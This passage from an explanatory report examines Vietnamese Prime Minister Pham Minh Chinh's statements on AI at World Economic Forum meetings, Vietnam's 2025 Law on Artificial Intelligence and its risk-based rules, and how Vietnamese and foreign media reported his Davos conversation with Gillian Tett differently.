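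Chinh also proposed two new institutions, an Asian Innovation Network and an Asian Innovation Portal. VOV's *PM Chinh puts forward key proposals, urges stronger leadership role for WEF* describes them most fully. The network would connect research institutes, universities and companies, with the WEF and China in leading roles. The portal would be a website offering practical help to start-ups and other small businesses. He said Vietnam was ready to take part and hoped the WEF, China and other partners would support both ideas. *Prime Minister calls on Asia to pioneer in promoting global economic integration* (Thuy Dung, 2025) covers the proposals more briefly. None of these reports includes a budget, a host country or a starting date.

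There is no sign that anyone has built the network or the portal. The WEF's article on the panel sets out the five directions but mentions neither proposal. Vietnam's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also doesn't mention them alongside the requests he made to the WEF's leaders in Tianjin about Ho Chi Minh City's technology centre and economic forum. The Asian proposals depended on the WEF and China to take the lead, and there is no record that either agreed.

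### The AI law

While Chinh was prime minister, Vietnam adopted AI rules much more specific than anything he is known to have said at the WEF. The National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, with 429 of 434 deputies in favour, according to Asia News Network's *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025). The law took effect on 1 March 2026, just over five weeks before he left office. Both dates appear in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government's full English translation, marked "for reference only".

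The law sorts AI systems into three levels of risk. A high-risk system could do significant harm to people's lives, health or legal rights, to the public interest or to national security. A medium-risk system could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated material. All other systems are low-risk. The provider, meaning the organisation that offers a system under its own name, classifies the system before putting it into use. It must report medium- and high-risk systems to the Ministry of Science and Technology.

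A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law's requirements. An outside body must assess some systems, while providers may assess the others themselves. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and inform the authorities. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone has followed the rules, the organisation using it generally has to compensate the victim, and may then seek repayment from the provider or developer.

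The law also covers the harms that Chinh did not mention in his answer to Friedman. It bans the use of AI to deceive or manipulate people systematically where this causes serious harm, to exploit children and other vulnerable groups, or to spread fake content that could seriously damage national security or public order. It also bans disabling human oversight. Providers must put machine-readable marks on audio, images and video that their systems generate, and anyone who uses AI to imitate a real person's face or voice must label the result clearly.

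The law has considerable gaps. It does not cover AI used only for defence, security or cryptography, so it does not address an "age without war". Companies classify their own systems, which gives them a reason to choose the lower level, although officials can order them to reclassify a system. The law mentions general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, only as something for the state to build or support. Systems in use before March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance.

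Much of the law's detail came after Chinh's premiership. The law left it to the prime minister to issue a list of high-risk systems, which was still pending when the government published its first detailed guidance on 30 April 2026 (Tilleke & Gibbins, *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree*, 2026). The list followed on 30 June and took effect on 15 August (Tilleke & Gibbins, *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung signed it (Nguyen, *List of high-risk artificial intelligence systems promulgated*, 2026).

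The Vietnamese government's list of high-risk AI systems includes 46 systems, most of them connected with transport (Viet Nam News, *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems*, 2026). The rest are in education, healthcare, banking, the courts, and ethnic and religious affairs. One education entry covers systems that automatically test, evaluate and rank learners (Thuy Dung, *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems*, 2026).

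### Why the speeches and the law differ

One explanation is that Chinh chose topics that would interest his audience of investors and foreign partners. His speeches outside the WEF support this. On 6 July 2025, eleven days after the Tianjin sessions, he addressed a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in Rio de Janeiro. VietnamPlus' *PM puts forth three important proposals at expanded BRICS summit* (2025) reports that he asked the group to promote a "fair, secure, safe and accessible global AI governance system" (VNA's wording) and said that AI should serve people instead of replacing them.

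He went a little further at the G20 in Johannesburg on 23 November 2025. According to VietnamPlus' *Vietnamese PM proposes three strategic priorities for fair and just future*, he spoke of "governance gaps" among the risks of rapid technological change and asked the G20 to lead in setting AI governance standards. VOV's *Vietnam calls on G20 to set fair and transparent AI governance standards* (2025) gives a similar account. Vietnam's AI law, passed less than three weeks later, commits the country to helping to shape such global standards.

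The other explanation is that risk was a low priority for him. His audiences don't fully explain why he said so little about it. Heads and senior officials of international organisations, who work with rules, attended the UN trade seminar, yet reports of the seminar contain nothing from him on governing AI. Investors also care about regulation, and he was willing to discuss intellectual property law with them. Even in Rio and Johannesburg he spoke in general terms, without mentioning a particular danger from AI systems or a way of testing them, and he combined his calls for governance with requests for digital infrastructure and training.

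The AI law is not strong evidence of his personal concern either. Nearly every deputy voted for it, and according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's briefing *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, it takes many of its concepts from the European Union's AI Act. Seven of the Vietnamese law's articles deal with classifying and managing risk, while ten deal with infrastructure, data, funding, training and support for business, which are quite close to the subjects of his WEF speeches.

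The difference probably reflects the settings more than indifference on Chinh's part, since he is unlikely to have first formed a view on AI governance in the eleven days after Tianjin. The sessions in Rio and Johannesburg both had artificial intelligence in their titles, while the Tianjin panel was about Asia's economic future. He seems to have talked about governing AI when the organisers put it on the agenda, and there is little evidence that he raised it otherwise.

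## How were the speeches reported in Vietnam and abroad?

Vietnamese state media mostly treated Chinh's WEF appearances as statements of government policy, in which AI had a small place. Foreign news organisations covered them for news about trade and diplomacy, and seldom mentioned AI. The coverage is easiest to compare for his 31-minute conversation with Gillian Tett at Davos, because several outlets reported on it. The conversation took place on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to the US presidency.

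### Five accounts of one conversation

Sources gave the session different titles. The World Economic Forum listed it simply as a conversation with the prime minister of Vietnam, while VNA's English report, published by VietnamPlus, described it as a special policy dialogue on "Vietnam's vision on innovation and global role". The WEF may have agreed this theme with the Vietnamese side in advance. Either way, the theme put innovation at the top of the Vietnamese reports.

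VNA's report opens with praise for the "powerful message" that Vietnam is an attractive choice for investors. It then covers the intelligent age and the AI programme Chinh described to Tett, a journalist whom the report at one point calls "the official". The harder questions, including those about China and the trade surplus with the United States, come later, but the report leaves out Trump and golf. It closes with Tett's compliments to Vietnam, applause from the participants and a statement that the session had spread word of the country's "great achievements".

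VGP's *Prime Minister shares Viet Nam's vision for innovation at 55th WEF annual* (2025) is shorter than VNA's report but follows much the same order. It ends after Chinh's answer on balancing China and the United States and omits the trade surplus. VOV also left out Trump and trade. Its assessment of the session came from Vietnam's deputy foreign minister, Nguyen Minh Hang, who praised Chinh's contribution.

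Bloomberg's story, which Hong Kong's South China Morning Post ran as *Vietnam confident of US ties under Trump*, begins with a telephone call between Trump and To Lam, the general secretary of Vietnam's Communist Party. Chinh told Tett about the call and added, "We think we can handle the relationship with the US." The story then covers tariffs, the trade surplus and golf. It does not mention AI from the headline through the answer about golf. The closest it comes is Chinh's interest in buying American "hi-tech items".

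The division between Vietnamese and foreign reports is not a clean one, however. VietNamNet, a Vietnamese news site, reported To Lam's contact with Trump, the trade surplus and the golf question, and left out AI entirely. (It also called Trump the "former" president, a day after his inauguration.)

| Account | Main emphasis | AI | Trade surplus | Trump and golf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNA, on VietnamPlus | Investment, innovation, the intelligent age | Must rest on Vietnamese data | Yes | No |
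| VGP | Innovation, the "smart era" | Must develop alongside the smart era | No | No |
| VOV | The intelligent age, infrastructure | Must rest on Vietnamese data | No | No |
| VietNamNet | Relations with major powers | None | Yes | Yes |
| Bloomberg, in the South China Morning Post | Relations with Trump | None | Yes | Yes |

Two accounts of the same answer can differ in detail. On the trade surplus, VNA reports that Chinh offered to import more in fields such as "aviation and high technology", while Bloomberg reports that he repeated a promise to buy Boeing planes. A trade reporter can follow up on Bloomberg's version by checking whether Vietnam orders the planes.

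### What the translations changed

According to VNA's English report, Chinh said the intelligent age must be closely linked with "intelligent minds and data-driven infrastructure". VGP reported that he linked it to "artificial intelligence and database", which is plainly about technology, whereas VNA's wording sounds like a remark about education.

The difference probably arose from the phrase "trí tuệ thông minh", roughly "smart intelligence", in VNA's Vietnamese text, which VUFO republished. The phrase is as odd in Vietnamese as in English. The normal term for AI is "trí tuệ nhân tạo", which VNA used in the next sentence. Chinh may have chosen the phrase to echo "kỷ nguyên thông minh", the Vietnamese for "intelligent age", or he may have misspoken, or a reporter may have written down the wrong word. VGP's version seems more likely to be what he meant, because AI goes naturally with databases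 and he went on to discuss both. "Data-driven infrastructure" is a loose translation of "cơ sở dữ liệu", which means "database".

VOV's report does not settle the matter. It uses "smart intelligence" in a subheading and "intelligent minds" in the text below, so it probably drew on VNA's copy or the same official summary.

Chinh apparently made two remarks on AI, but each agency's English report includes only one of them. VNA reports his remark on Vietnamese data but leaves AI out of his description of the age. VGP includes AI in that description but omits the remark on data.

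The data remark also reads differently in Vietnamese. VNA's English version is "the development of artificial intelligence (AI) in Vietnam must be based on Vietnamese data", which seems to cover anyone who develops AI in the country. The Vietnamese phrase "trí tuệ nhân tạo Việt Nam" can equally mean "Vietnamese AI", as in systems that Vietnamese organisations build. The end of the Vietnamese sentence is also ambiguous and can refer to either Vietnam's data or its databases.

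On the narrower reading, Chinh meant that AI developed in Vietnam should use the national databases his government was building, and he was not asking anything of foreign companies. That would fit his call for "Vietnamese AI" when he opened the data centre seven months later. But the wording is a reporter's paraphrase, so its grammar is weak evidence of what he meant.

VNA's Vietnamese text describes Vietnam as an attractive choice for investors amid competition between great powers. In the English report this became "amid global competition", which drops the reference to the rivalry between the United States and China, partly because of which companies were moving factories to Vietnam.

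The WEF recording has a Vietnamese audio track that could resolve the first two questions, but the session page has no transcript. Until someone publishes one, it isn't safe to quote "intelligent minds" as Chinh's own words.

### The golf answer

Tett asked Chinh whether he would play golf with Trump at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. Bloomberg quoted Chinh as replying that if golf benefited his country and people, "then I can play golf all day long". The audience chuckled. VietNamNet reported the same condition but quoted him as saying, "I have no hesitation and am ready to do so."

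The two versions of the answer have much the same meaning, though only one is funny. Bloomberg was probably quoting the English interpreter, while VietNamNet translated the Vietnamese into more formal English. If so, "all day long" may be the interpreter's phrase, and the best-known quote from Chinh's five WEF meetings may not be exactly what he said. The Vietnamese audio track could also settle this.

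The foreign press quoted the line for much longer than anything Chinh said about technology. In late March 2025, BBC's *Can Vietnam golf its way out of new Trump tariffs?* opened with it and quoted analysts on whether the approach could work. Stephen Olson, a former US trade negotiator, compared Chinh with Shinzo Abe, the Japanese prime minister who had played golf with Trump, but expected no special treatment for Vietnam. A week later the United States announced a 46% tariff on Vietnamese goods, which it then suspended for 90 days. On 21 May, Chinh and Trump's son Eric presided over the groundbreaking for a $1.5 billion Trump golf resort in northern Vietnam. DW's *Is Vietnam courting Trump family with luxury golf course?* (2025) reported that Hanoi had swiftly given the project preferential treatment.

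### The WEF's own articles

The WEF's staff wrote about Chinh after several of the meetings, usually briefly and as one leader among many. Their article on his first panel, *Viet Nam Prime Minister* (World Economic Forum, 2023), took its headline from the six economic headwinds he described. A January 2025 press release (World Economic Forum, 2025) listed him with the presidents of Ukraine and South Africa among the leaders who had presented their priorities on the opening day.

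After the June 2025 meeting in Tianjin, *Heads of state and political leaders gathered at ‘Summer Davos’*, by the WEF editor Spencer Feingold, included a short quotation or two from each leader. It quoted Chinh on his growth targets. The quotation about AI came from the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, who said it was "empowering thousands of industries" in China. By then Chinh was saying little about AI in public.

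### Tianjin in the foreign and Chinese press

Reports on the Tianjin panel on Asia's future differed in a similar way. Vietnam's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it "one of the most anticipated and significant sessions" of the forum and led with Chinh's five proposals for Asia. Free Malaysia Today's *Vietnam’s PM expects US trade deal before July tariff deadline* (2025) led with Chinh's hope that talks with Washington would produce a result in less than two weeks. The article did not mention the proposals or AI.

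Chinese outlets were apparently also interested in his friendliness towards China. VietnamPlus' *PM's active role at WEF Tianjin makes Chinese headlines* reports that they called him a "regular guest" of Summer Davos. Beijing Evening News quoted him on the loyalty between the two countries, and the Tianjin city government's website covered his appeal to Chinese businesses. China News Service covered the panel in more detail and reported his idea for an Asian Innovation Network. Xinhua and Global Times reported his talks with Li Qiang.

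VNA's summary of the Chinese coverage doesn't mention AI. As a Vietnamese state agency, VNA had good reason to select warm coverage and leave out anything awkward. The summary is decent evidence that Chinese media covered the visit, but it doesn't reliably show how much they wrote about technology or whether anyone criticised Chinh.

### Why the accounts differ

Trump's return to office explains much of the Davos coverage. Vietnam sold far more to the United States than it bought, Trump was threatening tariffs, and Chinh had disclosed a telephone call between the two countries' leaders. Chinh's AI remarks gave reporters less news because the main policies behind them were already public. They were also among many on the subject at Davos that week. Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum 2025 at Davos* counted 75 sessions on AI and digital subjects, with speakers such as Dario Amodei, head of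 the AI company Anthropic, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

The Tianjin report came five months into Trump's term, but the foreign press had much the same priorities when Joe Biden was president. A year before the Tett conversation, GZERO Media's *Friendshoring and the curious case of Vietnam* had also used Chinh's Davos appearance for a story about trade, in this case the shift of Western business away from geopolitical rivals. Foreign editors seem to have been interested in Vietnam mainly as a place where companies make things for export, and Trump made that interest more urgent.

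Tett's questions also prompted Chinh's golf answer and probably led him to say more about the surplus. They can't explain why the reports differed, since every reporter had the same conversation to work from.

The duties of state media explain more of that. VNA and VGP both exist partly to publicise policy, which fits their choice of subjects, the flattering endings and the absence of a joke about flattering a foreign president. Chinh's comments on Trump may also have been sensitive, because some of the discussions with the American side were still confidential, according to VietNamNet. But VietNamNet published both the joke and the contact with Trump, so there was evidently no general ban on reporting them.

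VGP most likely omitted the remark on Vietnamese data because its English article is short and an editor had to cut something. Publicity does not explain the omission either, since the remark stated government policy and might have pleased readers at home.

### Independent analysis

There appears to be almost no independent analysis of Chinh's remarks on AI at these meetings. A GZERO Media article mentions AI in one clause, reporting that he wants to raise education standards for advanced manufacturing in "semiconductors, AI, and green technology". The rest of the article covers investment, China and the oddity of a communist leader courting capitalists. It gives 2050 as his target for Vietnam to reach high-income status, while the Vietnamese reports and the WEF give 2045.

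Digital Watch, which specialises in digital policy, lists 18 sessions at Davos in January 2025 in which AI was prominent. It leaves out the Tett conversation, which is fair because little of that half-hour was about AI. The same overview criticises the Davos debates for failing to reflect "the growing AI dynamism in Asia and the Middle East", which remarks like Chinh's might have helped to address.

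The political scientist Bich Tran (2025), in *Vietnam's Navigation of the Second Trump Administration*, cites the WEF recording instead of a news report, although she dates the conversation to 22 January. She uses it only to show Chinh's confidence that Vietnam could manage relations with Washington, and then examines how tariffs and cuts in American aid tested that confidence. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison between his statements on AI and Vietnam's budgets, laws or computing capacity.
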